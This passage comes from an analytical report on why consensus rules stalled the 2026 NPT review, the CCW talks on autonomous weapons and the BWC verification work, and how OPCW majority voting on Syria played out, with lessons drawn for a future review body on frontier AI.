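| A call on nuclear-weapon states to declare that they will not use nuclear weapons first | Deleted | All five except China, which already has such a policy |
| A call for US–Russian talks to replace New START, the last treaty limiting their arsenals, which expired in February 2026 | Deleted | The United States |
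| Human control over nuclear weapons, and the risks of combining them with AI | A general mention of discussing emerging technologies | Russia |
| The IAEA's five safety principles for the Zaporizhzhia plant | Deleted | Russia |
| North Korea's nuclear weapons | Deleted | Russia |
| Concern about new arrangements for stationing nuclear weapons with allies | Deleted | The United States and its NATO allies |
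| Open sessions at each review for questioning nuclear-weapon states about their disarmament reports | Private sessions, in the next cycle only | All five |

Elbahtimy's *One Day To Go* (2026) also notes that the second revision required nuclear-weapon states to "agree to measures necessary to prevent nuclear war", while the third required them only to "explore voluntary measures".

Rauf writes that only Russia opposed the AI passage. If he is right, one state was enough to remove a safeguard that others could have accepted. Those others may have included the United States and China, since Bessent said six months later that their presidents had agreed on a similar principle.

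The majority did prevail on the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which would outlaw all nuclear explosions. US negotiators tried to remove support for the treaty from the text, and most other parties refused. According to Flatoff and Kimball, the final draft still included the need for nuclear-weapon states to ratify it and to keep their moratoriums on testing. A large group can therefore defend a passage under consensus if its members make clear they will not accept the text without it.

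### The sentence about Iran

One paragraph in the last draft was in square brackets, which negotiators use to mark disputed wording. It expressed concern about states breaking their inspection agreements and ended with the statement that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The NPT already prohibits Iran from acquiring them, so the argument was largely about whether to single Iran out.

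The United States insisted on naming Iran. Many other states also wanted the conference to express concern about the IAEA Board of Governors' finding that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement. Iran rejected the reference. It also objected that Viet had dropped earlier wording condemning US and Israeli attacks on its IAEA-inspected nuclear facilities. Those attacks began in June 2025 and resumed in February 2026.

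Viet had dealt with other disputes by deleting the disputed passage, which works if all sides can accept the omission. South Korea regretted losing the paragraph on North Korea, but this did not decide the outcome. Deletion could not settle the dispute over Iran, because the United States would not accept a document that omitted the issue and Iran rejected the sentence about it. In the earlier example of five states, everyone could always accept some weak text, but here no text was acceptable to all unless one government gave way.

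Other disputes could have blocked the text. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) calls the Iran conflict the primary cause of the failure but says the review might have failed for another reason without it. Rauf considers the sentence only a trigger and blames the nuclear-armed states and their allies for removing meaningful disarmament commitments.

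### The president's decision not to table the text

On the morning of 22 May, in a meeting of about 12 minutes, the conference adopted its procedural report section by section. It also set the next review for 2031, after its president, Viet, found no consensus for a Dutch proposal to shorten the cycle. At the end of the transcript, the United Nations' *(16th meeting) Review Conference of the Parties to the Treaty* (2026), Viet says that his draft could not achieve consensus and suspends the meeting for more talks. When delegates returned at about five in the afternoon, he told them he would not put the draft forward.

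According to Elbahtimy's *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (2026), the power to table a text is among the strongest a president has. Tabling a text forces every government to accept it or object in front of the others. A government that dislikes being isolated may back down, though Russia did not in 2022.

In 2026 Iran would have had to block the text if Viet had kept the sentence, and the United States would have had to if he had removed it. "I wanted to maintain my neutrality", he told reporters, adding that no state had blocked consensus, because he had never put the document forward. Rauf says China reportedly suggested this course. Some delegations thanked Viet for not deepening the divisions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *NPT News in Review, Vol. 21, No. 9* (2026).

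Viet's decision not to table the last draft did not prevent a public quarrel. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that the US delegate accused Iran of holding the other parties "hostage" and said his own government had been ready to accept the draft. Russia's delegate regretted that Viet had not tabled it. Because he had not, neither government had to prove its willingness, and nobody can tell whether Iran would have been the only one to object. Not tabling a text protects the president's neutrality as well as any government that would have rejected it.

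The UN lists a "Final Document" for 2026, but its three parts contain only the organisation of the conference, its papers, and the summary records with a list of participants. The United Nations' *Final Document* (2005) has the same three parts because the states at that review also failed to agree on substance.

### The attempt to save the review reforms

At the closing session, the United States proposed taking paragraphs 37 to 43, on improving the review process, out of the draft and adopting them as a separate decision. These paragraphs covered the sessions on nuclear-weapon states' reports, among other things. The preparatory committee had nearly agreed on a package of such reforms in May 2025, according to *Divisions Among Nuclear States Mar NPT Meeting* (Kimball, 2025).

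Japan supported the US proposal and Russia rejected it. China's delegate said picking out part of a package was "not feasible". Viet concluded that there was no consensus, and the reforms failed along with the rest of the package. Chatham House attributes the attempt to Viet and says Iran also blocked it, while the United Nations attributes it to the United States and reports opposition only from Russia and China.

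China's objection has some logic, because a government may accept a paragraph it dislikes in a package in return for gains elsewhere. If others can then save the paragraphs they like and drop the rest, that government has made a concession for nothing. It would have been easier to separate the reforms at the start, before anyone had traded anything for them. The founders of an AI review body could likewise separate decisions on its meeting dates, reporting forms and budget from the start, so that a quarrel over one country's conduct cannot block them.

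### What was different in 1995, 2000 and 2010

The United Nations' *Rules of Procedure* (1995) set out two tasks for the 1995 conference, to review the treaty and to decide on its extension. Under Article X, a majority of all the NPT's parties could extend it after its initial 25-year term, either indefinitely or for fixed periods. The conference handled the two tasks largely separately, according to the Acronym Institute's *Indefinite Extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1995).

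The parties extended the treaty indefinitely on 11 May 1995 without a vote (United Nations, *Verbatim Record of the 17th Meeting*, 1995). By then a majority had publicly backed this option, and the parties noted in the decision that this majority existed. Opponents knew they would lose a vote, so they had little to gain by holding out. The majority rule therefore helped to produce agreement even though nobody used it. Rule 28 has no such effect, because governments do not expect the conference to use it.

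In 1995 the parties adopted three decisions and a resolution. The decisions extended the treaty, set out principles for disarmament and non-proliferation, and strengthened the review process. The resolution concerned the Middle East. The parties could not agree on an assessment of how the treaty had worked, but this did not undo the four texts.

Separate texts can still be part of one bargain. Rauf describes the Middle East resolution as essential to persuading Arab states to accept the extension. The extension took effect permanently, but none of the resolution's main demands has been met in the 31 years since. States that split a bargain into separate decisions therefore need to watch which parts take effect at once and which depend on later goodwill.

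The 2000 and 2010 conferences did agree on final documents. In 2000 the nuclear-weapon states gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals, and in 2010 the parties adopted an action plan. The United Nations' *Final Document* (2010) begins with a review of how the treaty had operated, but the president issued that review on his own responsibility. The parties adopted by consensus only the conclusions and recommendations for future action, so they did not have to agree on who had failed to do what since the last conference.

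Good relations between the great powers make agreement easier but are not necessary. Before the 1985 review, nuclear arsenals were near their Cold War peak and Israel had bombed a reactor in Iraq that was under IAEA inspection. Chatham House recalls that the United States and the Soviet Union still worked together to reach consensus. Both wanted to preserve the treaty, whose initial term had ten years left. Since 1995 the treaty has had no expiry date, so a government can let a review fail and still keep the treaty.

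### Does the missing document matter?

One reason to think the lack of a final document matters little is that the treaty's obligations continue without one. After the 2026 conference, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said that the parties' legal commitments and obligations remained. Many delegations had said much the same in 2022, according to the UN account of that meeting. Hund reports that Mexico argued in 2026 that the commitments of 1995, 2000 and 2010 stay valid whether or not a later conference agrees on anything. IAEA inspectors also do not need a final document to do their work.

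Elbahtimy calls this reasoning "self-soothing". He argues that a treaty's strength comes from political authority and its parties' continued investment in it, as well as its legal text. Three failures in a row show that the parties disagree about the treaty's purpose and its main problems. Viet called the third failure "disastrous for this regime", and Chatham House expects that spending political effort on the NPT will become harder to justify. Several of these people had worked for an agreement or have careers in the field, so they have a reason to see reviews as important, but they also know the field best.

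Adopting the 2026 draft might also have done harm. In *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, Kimball (2026) says the draft would have formally reaffirmed support for the treaty and for the decisions of 1995, 2000 and 2010. But Rauf points out that by the third revision the parties would only have "recalled" those earlier commitments. He and Chatham House think the text weakened them. A nuclear-weapon state could later have cited that text as the new standard. With no new document, the 2010 commitments remain the latest that all parties have accepted.

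Frontier AI has no treaty that would stay in force after a failed review, so the argument that failed reviews do little harm is much weaker for AI, at least until governments agree on some lasting duties.

The two sides make different predictions about the NPT. If failed reviews erode the treaty's authority, more parties should threaten to withdraw, resist inspections or consider acquiring nuclear weapons after a failed review than after a successful one, even when the threats they face are similar. If reviews matter little, such behaviour should depend on those threats and not on whether a review produced a final document.

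The record so far does not establish whether failed reviews erode the treaty. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, less than three years after the successful 2000 review. The 2005 review failed but the 2010 review succeeded, so one failure does not make the next inevitable. The UN still counted 191 parties in May 2026, after the failures of 2015 and 2022. But erosion could be slow, and three reviews in a row had never failed before.

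Counting withdrawals also cannot separate the effect of a failed review from that of the conflict that caused it. The war in Ukraine prevented agreement on the 2022 document and gave some governments new reasons to want nuclear protection. Cabinet papers and parliamentary debates would be better evidence. If they showed officials citing the failed reviews when they decided to refuse stricter inspections or keep a weapons option open, Elbahtimy's case would be much stronger. If officials discussed only their neighbours and allies, the missing documents would look like a result of wider tensions rather than a cause of these decisions. Researchers could also check whether nuclear-weapon states did anything after 2000 and 2010 because of the commitments in those years' documents. If they did little, the lack of new documents has probably done little harm.

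## What has consensus produced on autonomous and biological weapons?

Consensus has produced agreed texts on both subjects, but no new legal duty for any state. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) have since 2014 discussed autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without anyone approving the strike. In November 2026 the parties agreed to develop an instrument by 2028, but left open whether it will be binding. The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention have accepted most of a text meant to strengthen that treaty, but none of it takes effect until they adopt all of it.

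The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), concluded in 1980, restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its rules are in separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and other subjects, and the parties can add more. The 128 parties, including China, Russia and the United States, decide by consensus. Their talks on autonomous weapons are a close precedent for a review body on frontier AI, because in both cases the technology is moving quickly and the states that lead in it have the most to lose from limits.

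### From "possible measures" to "an instrument"

Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* traces the talks to informal meetings of experts in 2014, 2015 and 2016. The parties then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, open to all of them, and have renewed its mandate several times. In 2021 they told the group to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). In 2023 they asked for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, *Final report*, 2025). Under the 2026 mandate the group is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The parties asked for something more definite each time, but never told the group to negotiate a treaty.

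The group met for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 under a Dutch ambassador, Robert in den Bosch. He gave delegates a draft and revised it as they commented. By December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) contained wording that delegates had accepted provisionally, on the understanding that no part was final until they had agreed on the whole text.

On 4 September 2026 the group adopted its elements by consensus. They describe what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon and affirm that international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to such weapons. They also require control and human judgment to ensure that their use complies with that law, and list measures to reduce risks and keep people accountable. A few days later, In den Bosch called this "a monumental result" at a preparatory meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting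 Parties to the Convention*.

Other delegates at that meeting described the concessions made to reach agreement. Brazil's delegate said that every earlier version had mentioned the need for these weapons to be reliable and predictable, and for their use to be traceable, and that the final version dropped this and diluted the language on prohibitions. Mexico wanted firmer provisions against bias, and Cuba and Panama regretted the loss of ethical considerations. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. The Ukrainian outlet RBC-Ukraine reported that US and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending the text and removed a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike.

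Austria had warned a year earlier that adopting a poor definition for the sake of consensus could damage the discussions "for decades or even centuries", according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. The United States replied that the group could have both quality and consensus. In March 2026 Belgium cautioned against deleting paragraphs in a "consensus spree", according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation.

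The text still has some value because China, India, Russia and the United States have all accepted the same description of these weapons, one the US delegate said had long eluded the group. If governments later agree on limits, they will have less room to argue about which weapons the limits cover. But the elements are not binding, and the group adopted them without prejudice to future discussions, so a state can reopen them.

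### What seven states proposed and what the conference adopted

The Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November until shortly before 5 a.m. on Saturday 21 November, a few hours past its scheduled close. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a legally binding instrument. RBC-Ukraine, citing the Guardian, reports that they wanted a treaty within a year. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026) reports that Ireland also led a group of 50 states that proposed a timetable. Under it, experts would negotiate for 25 days over three sessions in 2027 and give a draft protocol to that year's annual meeting.

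Khaama Press, an Afghan outlet relaying Reuters, reported that about 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal. In September, Russia's delegate had said that existing law fully covers these weapons, that each state should choose its own methods of human control, and that the weapons could reduce harm to civilians. The US delegate said that month that the group would need several years, more sessions and technical subgroups to develop an instrument. At the conference, the United States proposed taking five years, according to RBC-Ukraine. Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia had obstructed the talks in bad faith but that the Americans had looked for a compromise.

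Reports differ on the positions of some other military powers. Bot Mutiny lists France and Germany among the 50 states that called for a strict negotiating mandate in October. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian report that also relays the Guardian, lists both among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement in November, alongside Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey. France's position in September could explain the difference. Its delegate said the mandate could be for negotiations, but that France would work with others on a mandate all could accept.

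*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia would not accept the word "negotiate". Delegates settled on "elaborate" instead. The experts will work through 2027 and 2028. In the second year they are to advise the parties on the instrument's legal form, and a binding protocol is one of the options.

The two-year term is much closer to the one year the seven states wanted than to the five the United States proposed. The seven obtained only a promise to return to the question of legal form. The change of verb may matter less than it seems, because even a mandate to negotiate a treaty would have let any party block its text. But under that mandate opponents would have had to reject particular rules, while for the next two years they can also dispute whether there should be any binding rules at all.

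### How a dispute over observers prevented the review

The conference's provisional agenda included a review of "the scope and operation of the Convention and its annexed protocols", but the review never took place. On the first morning, Russia objected to letting observers, including the European Union and civil society organisations, join the debate. This blocked the agenda and stopped proceedings before noon, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. The conference president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thoni, moved the talks into closed consultations. Diplomats told the Greek outlet InfoCom (2026) that some formal sessions were cancelled because of Russia's procedural objections.

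The quarrel had been building for years.

| Meeting | What happened |
|---|---|
| Annual meeting, November 2023 | Russia objected to observers; delegates held the whole meeting informally and negotiated the outcome behind closed doors |
| Annual meeting, November 2024 | Russia made its consent to the rules of procedure depend on limits for observers; delegates again met informally |
| Annual meeting, November 2025 | Three regional groups at first found no one willing to chair; Uganda's ambassador took the post on condition that the meeting shrank from three days to one |
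| Preparatory committee, September 2026 | Russia accepted the rules for that session only, provided that observers kept to their specialities and accused no state |
| Review conference, November 2026 | Russia blocked the agenda; delegates held no formal review |

Reaching Critical Will's *CCW meeting of high contracting parties concludes with lowest common denominator outcomes* calls the informal 2023 meeting unprecedented. The 2024 meeting was also informal, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW meeting made informal due to Russia’s objections to civil society* (2024). The 2025 meeting had no general debate and lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*.

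At the September opening, according to the United Nations transcript, Russia's delegate said observers had used the 2022 and 2023 meetings to make far-fetched accusations against parties. He argued that the rules give non-governmental bodies no automatic right to speak in plenary sessions. States create treaties and bear the duties under them, so they have a fair claim to decide who speaks. But campaigners told The Straits Times they suspected Russia wanted to avoid criticism of its alleged use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine.

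If the parties cannot agree on how observers may take part, delegates meet informally and can leave the observers outside. This fallback favours the state that objects, whatever its motive. Russia therefore got much of what it wanted by refusing to agree, and had little reason to compromise. The exclusion also affected states that have not joined the convention. Antena 3 reports that Egypt's delegation shouted at the president on the last day because several of them had been shut out. Egypt has signed the convention but is not a party.

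Blocking decisions on procedure also uses up time. The conference had five days for a formal review and a new mandate, and delegates finished only the mandate. At the Non-Proliferation Treaty reviews, by contrast, delegates spent weeks debating how the treaty was working but did not agree on what to do next.

A review body for frontier AI would be more vulnerable to this tactic because companies and independent researchers hold much of the technical knowledge it would need. Its founders could write observers' rights into its charter and let a simple majority settle the agenda and other procedural questions. A state could then no longer block discussion, though it could still block any decision that required consensus.

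### An achievement or a missed opportunity?

Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called the new mandate a "significant achievement". She conceded that Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding instrument concluded by the end of 2026, but said the path to one was "still open", according to Anews. She was also disappointed that procedural disputes had prevented a review of the convention at a time of growing conflict. In den Bosch had already said in March that governments would miss Guterres's deadline (Al-Monitor, 2026).

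The International Committee of the Red Cross said it "regrets" that the conference did not agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots spoke of a "watered-down mandate", according to AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, blamed the consensus principle for an "empty agreement". A diplomat from a country that wants new law told InfoCom that the result was disappointing but could have been much worse.

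Nakamitsu compared the mandate with having none, which was a real possibility after the first day, while the Red Cross and the campaigners compared it with what most governments had asked for. Nakamitsu and the campaigners also have an interest in how the mandate is judged, because her office supports the talks and the campaigners want governments to consider other forums.

The convention's record gives some support to the pessimists. In 2006 its review conference failed to agree on a protocol for anti-vehicle and similar mines after five years of work, as Austria's delegate complained in a United Nations record. The last new restrictions on weapons themselves date from the mid-1990s. The parties also adopted a protocol in 2003 on clearing unexploded munitions after a war, though it mainly deals with what weapons leave behind. Antena 3 is therefore slightly too harsh in saying that the CCW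 has produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years.

The experts' recommendation in 2028 will be a better test of the slow consensus approach than the wording of the mandate. If Russia and the United States accept a binding protocol with real limits, the approach will have achieved something that a treaty without them could not. If they accept only a restatement of existing law, the campaigners will have been right that the extra years achieved little.

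### Leaving the consensus forum

States that want to go further have three ways round the veto. One is Article 8 of the convention, which lets a party propose a new protocol in writing. The UN Secretary-General then asks all parties for their views and, if a majority agree, must convene a negotiating conference open to all states. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) puts the threshold at 65 of the 128 parties and says 66 had declared themselves ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text.

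That is a thin majority, and some of the 66 might not want to start a conference over the objections of Russia and the United States. Even if a conference began, opponents could argue that they keep a veto over the final text, because Article 8 requires the conference to adopt a protocol in the same manner as the convention itself, which negotiators adopted by consensus.

The second way is through the UN General Assembly, where members vote. In October 2026 its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a resolution calling for negotiations. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it, and China abstained. More states supported it than belong to the CCW. The Assembly could go further and open negotiations itself under rules that allow a vote on the treaty's text.

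The General Assembly has adopted a text by vote after consensus failed before. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty at a UN conference. Days later its supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. China and Russia abstained. China joined the treaty in 2020, but Russia has not. Delegates could combine the two methods, seeking consensus to win as much support as possible for a text and voting if a few states block it.

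The third way is for willing governments to negotiate outside the UN. In 1997, Canada led them to a ban on anti-personnel mines, after CCW talks had produced only restrictions. Its parties have destroyed tens of millions of stockpiled mines. In 2008, Norway did the same for cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. A majority willing to leave can thus write a stronger text and carry it out among its members.

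China, Russia and the United States joined neither treaty. The United States supplied Ukraine with cluster munitions in 2023 and with anti-personnel mines in 2024. When a military power stays out of a treaty, its neighbours' commitment can also weaken. In March 2026 Al-Monitor noted that European states had recently withdrawn from the mine ban because of Russian threats. After years under the ban, these states no longer felt safe with a limit that Russia did not share.

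Singapore's delegate applied the same reasoning to autonomous weapons in September, saying that a binding treaty would hardly be effective without the states that have significant capabilities in such weapons. South Africa wanted a mandate to negotiate but warned that moving the talks elsewhere would deepen divisions. Defenders of a separate treaty can reply that its members would at least stop buying and using the banned weapons, which would shrink the market for them, and that other states can join later. This argument is stronger for weapons that many countries might buy than for frontier AI, where a few countries host nearly all the developers.

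The majority's threat to leave can be useful even if it never does. Russia said in September that discussing the subject in another forum would be counterproductive, so it has something to lose if the majority leaves. That may help explain why Russia accepted work on "an instrument" at all, though no Russian official has said so.

### The biological weapons working group

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspectors to check compliance. Negotiators spent six years on an inspection protocol before the United States rejected the draft in 2001. In December 2022 the treaty's Ninth Review Conference made a less ambitious attempt, agreeing by consensus to set up a working group to recommend measures on compliance and verification, scientific advances, transparency, national laws, international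 cooperation and emergency response. In a statement in EIN Presswire's *The Ninth Biological Weapons Convention Review Conference*, the US government called the decision "a step forward", though it lacked some improvements the United States had proposed.

The group began work in 2023 and has negotiated its text piece by piece. By August 2026 delegations had accepted more than 90 per cent of it, but the accepted passages have no effect until the parties adopt the whole text. Hard questions remain, including whether a new body of scientific advisers should itself decide by consensus. The group holds its last scheduled session from 7 to 11 December 2026.

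Agreement on, say, 90 per cent of a text is a poor guide to its chance of adoption. Delegates usually settle the easy paragraphs first, so the remaining tenth can contain most of the disagreement. If ten disputed points remain and delegates have an independent 90 per cent chance of settling each one, they have only about a 35 per cent chance of settling all ten. As in the nuclear reviews, governments can also withdraw their support for earlier passages if they dislike the last ones.

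The CCW's experts reduced this risk by completing a separate stage in September, when they adopted their elements in a report that the procedural dispute in November could not undo. If the biological weapons group's final session fails, the group will have no comparable result, only a draft that a later meeting could take up. The treaty would still ban biological weapons and still lack any means to check compliance.

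Leaving the consensus forum would be harder to justify for biological weapons than it was for landmines, because verification is useful largely for checking the states that others suspect. The United States has accused Russia of keeping an offensive biological weapons programme, which Russia denies. An inspection agreement among willing states could build trust between them and develop methods for later use, but inspectors would have no access to Russian laboratories unless Russia joined.

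## What happens when a standing body can vote?

Unlike the biological weapons treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has an organisation that checks whether states comply. Since 2018 its members have voted several times at their annual and special sessions, over the objections of Russia and Syria. The same governments keep to consensus at their five-yearly reviews, and the last two reviews ended without an agreed final document. The votes gave the organisation new powers and the money to use them, but they did not get Syria to comply.

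### What the treaty allows

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague has 193 member states, which meet as the Conference of the States Parties. Under Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Conference settles questions of procedure by a simple majority of members present and voting. On matters of substance, members should seek consensus. If they cannot reach it when a decision is due, the chair defers the vote for 24 hours and keeps trying for agreement. After that, two thirds of the members present and voting can adopt the decision. The 24 hours begin when a member asks for a vote, according to The Trench, a website on chemical and biological disarmament, so a single state can force a decision as well as delay one.

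The Executive Council has a stricter rule, under which two thirds of all its 41 members, or 28, must vote in favour. An abstention can therefore have the same effect as a no vote, as the Washington think tank FDD (2021) points out. In July 2020 the Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and sites behind three attacks in 2017. The vote was 29 to 3 with 9 abstentions, so the decision would have failed if two of its supporters had abstained.

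Article VIII also reserves 16 Council seats, as a rule, for the members with the most significant chemical industries in each region. Since 14 members can block a decision by voting no or abstaining, these states can protect themselves if they act together, but none of them has a veto. A council for frontier AI could reserve seats for states with AI developers in the same way, but there are so few such states that the seats would give them much less protection.

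### The votes on Syria

Before 2018, OPCW fact-finders could establish whether someone had used a chemical weapon in Syria, but not who had used it. A joint OPCW-UN team had named perpetrators until late 2017, when Russia vetoed its renewal in the Security Council. On 30 May 2018, eleven states asked for a special session of the Conference to address the problem.

The session opened four weeks later with a vote on its agenda. According to OPCW's *Report of the Fourth Special Session* (2018), 98 states voted for the agenda and nine, including China, Iran, Russia and Syria, voted against it, so the debate went ahead. OPCW members then defeated five amendments, none of which won more than 23 votes. On the second day they adopted a British draft instructing OPCW staff to identify those responsible for attacks in Syria. At the conventional weapons conference in November 2026, by contrast, Russia's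 objection to the agenda was enough to stop proceedings on the first morning.

In November 2018 Russia and China proposed a decision on "preserving the integrity" of the organisation. The British government, in a statement carried by Parallel Parliament (2018), called it an attempt to reverse the June decision. The proposal failed. The Conference also voted on its budget, which members had always adopted by consensus until then, according to a Reuters report in The Moscow Times (2018). The budget included a 2.4% increase, partly to pay for the new investigations. Iran and Russia proposed three amendments to hold spending flat and lost each vote by about three to one.

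In April 2021 the Conference suspended Syria's rights to vote, stand for election to the Council and hold office in the organisation. According to Quinn, in *OPCW*, Syria can regain these rights once the OPCW's Director-General reports that the country has taken the required measures, which include resolving 19 open questions about the chemical weapons it declared.

| Vote in the Conference | For | Against | Abstained | Votes needed |
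|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify those responsible for attacks, June 2018 | 82 | 24 | 26 | 71 |
| Russian and Chinese draft, November 2018 | 30 | 82 | 31 | 75 |
| Budget for 2019, November 2018 | 99 | 27 | 18 | 84 |
| Suspend Syria's rights, April 2021 | 87 | 15 | 34 | 68 |
| Budget for 2022–23, late 2021 | 102 | 12 | 18 | 76 |

The Conference leaves out abstentions when it calculates two thirds. In June 2018, 132 members voted or abstained, counting the abstentions reported by SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. Two thirds of 132 is 88, so the 82 votes in favour would not have been enough if abstentions had counted. The suspension of Syria's rights would also have failed, with 87 votes in favour and 91 needed. Some of those who abstained might have chosen differently under another rule. But many governments prefer to stay out of a quarrel between great powers, and the founders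 of an AI body would have to decide whether abstentions should be able to block a decision.

Members continued to decide most other matters without a vote. At the November 2018 session, these included each state's share of the costs, staff regulations and a special fund for cybersecurity (OPCW, *Report of the Twenty-Third Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, 2018). In 2021, members gave the Director-General, Fernando Arias, a second term by consensus. One member had voiced opposition but did not object when the decision came up.

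### The same states at the reviews

Members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) voted on the 2019 budget in The Hague on 20 November 2018 and opened their fourth review conference there the next morning. The chair, Agustín Vásquez Gómez of El Salvador, circulated a draft, concluded from the comments that delegates could not reach consensus, and issued a report on his own authority. In the *Chairperson's Report of the Proceedings of the Fourth Special Session* (OPCW, 2018), he writes that delegates had treated the text as a single package, as they do at the nuclear reviews.

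The treaty allowed a vote. Under Article VIII, a review is a special session of the Conference, so the two-thirds rule applies to it too. Albalawi and Burck (2023) confirm that consensus at reviews is customary, not legally required.

Richard Guthrie, who followed the meeting day by day, reports in CBW Events' *The Fifth CWC Review Conference* (2023) that before the fifth review, in May 2023, some governments considered using the voting rule to adopt a final document, while others saw political drawbacks in doing so. Delegates had only five days, half as long as at the third review. They came close to agreement on industrial inspections, staffing and the attendance of non-governmental organisations. But Russia and Syria rejected any mention of Syria's use of chemical weapons, according to Rozei's *CWC Review Conference Fails to Achieve Consensus* (2023). The chair, Henk Cor van der Kwast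 of the Netherlands, ended the substantive talks on Thursday afternoon, a day early. The next day, states adopted a factual report noting that there was no consensus on a final document.

A state that asked for a vote when the talks collapsed could have had one on Friday afternoon, before the conference closed, as long as a finished text was ready, so lack of time does not by itself explain why there was no vote.

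Albalawi and Burck give a better explanation, which is that states use annual sessions to run the organisation and see reviews as the place to interpret the treaty and set its direction. States want everyone to agree on interpretation and direction because the value of that work lies in showing what all members accept. In practice, members do not divide the work so neatly. At the 2021 annual session they voted on a point of interpretation, deciding that police use of aerosols that act on the central nervous system falls outside the treaty's exception for law enforcement.

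The majority also had little to gain from a vote. It already had an investigation team and a budget, and neither depended on the review. A final document adopted by vote would have added a condemnation that Russia and Syria would have disowned, and it might have lost the majority some goodwill among governments that dislike voting on principle. Jakob reports in *Chemical weapon control and disarmament* that some delegations said at the close that they were glad nobody had forced a vote.

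Instead, France read out a statement for 71 states that regretted the lack of consensus and repeated their support for the treaty. CBW Events' *The closing of the Fifth Review Conference and some reflections* (2023) gives the number as 71, while OPCW's *Report of the Fifth Special Session* (2023) lists 74. Ecuador spoke for 57 states on the need to investigate attacks in Syria, and Russia spoke for a group of 11.

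These figures suggest that supporters could have won a vote, but not with certainty. If all 71 had voted for a final document, opponents would have needed 36 votes to defeat it. But supporting the treaty in general terms is easier than condemning Syria, and if only the 57 had voted yes, 29 votes against would have defeated it. Russia had shown earlier that week that it could attract more support in a secret ballot, when it won 45 votes in the election of two vice-chairs from Eastern Europe, against 91 for Lithuania and 86 for North Macedonia. A joint statement avoided the risk of defeat because it needs no minimum number of signatures and nobody counts those who decline to sign.

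The majority kept to consensus and so also gave up, at least for the moment, the passages on which delegates had nearly agreed. Guthrie thought these passages could become decisions at a later annual session, and that November Arias said his staff were already using the common ground as a guide.

### Did the outvoted leave or stop paying?

Opponents of the 2018 decision said that voting would turn a technical organisation into a political weapon. In *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Bassam Al-Sabbagh* (2018), Syria's ambassador called the decision politicised and without legal basis. The Russian government warned in *Russia's Position on Entrusting the OPCW with Attributive Functions* (Russian Embassy in Nepal, 2018) that such initiatives would deepen the organisation's split. Pakistan's ambassador said in 2021 that a lack of consensus brings only "politicization and hollow grandstanding". This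 argument is serious because inspectors need governments to believe that their findings are based on evidence rather than on what a majority wants.

Russia also made a legal argument. Its delegate told the 2023 review that identifying perpetrators goes beyond the OPCW's mandate and belongs to the Security Council, where Russia has a veto. Supporters of the decision can reply that Article VIII allows the Conference to review compliance and to decide on any matter within the treaty's scope.

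No state left the treaty over the votes. It had 193 parties in both 2018 and December 2023. Albalawi and Burck argue that withdrawal would badly damage Russia's reputation and commercial interests, and that Russia does more to weaken the organisation from within. Russia votes against the budget, questions the staff's impartiality and uses meetings to spread its own account of the attacks. They trace this policy to Russia's entry into the Syrian war in 2015, three years before the first of these votes. The votes therefore did not create the split, though they may have deepened it.

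There is less evidence on how voting affects funding. In November 2018 the Conference voted 97 to 25 on what to do with a cash surplus from 2016. Russia reserved the right to withhold an amount equal to its share of the surplus if the organisation did not credit that share against Russia's next contribution. Withholding so little would not have removed Russia's right to vote, which a member loses only when its debts reach two full years of contributions. Russia continued to vote against later budgets, so it cannot have fallen that far behind. The organisation kept running and opened a new laboratory in 2023.

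Votes against the organisation's budget fell from 27 in 2018 to 12 in 2021, whereas opposition should have spread if voting was driving members away. The fall is only weak evidence of acceptance, because the two budgets differed and several states abstained in 2021 to protest against voting itself. Laos said it abstained on the annual report that year to reject the paragraphs about the investigation team.

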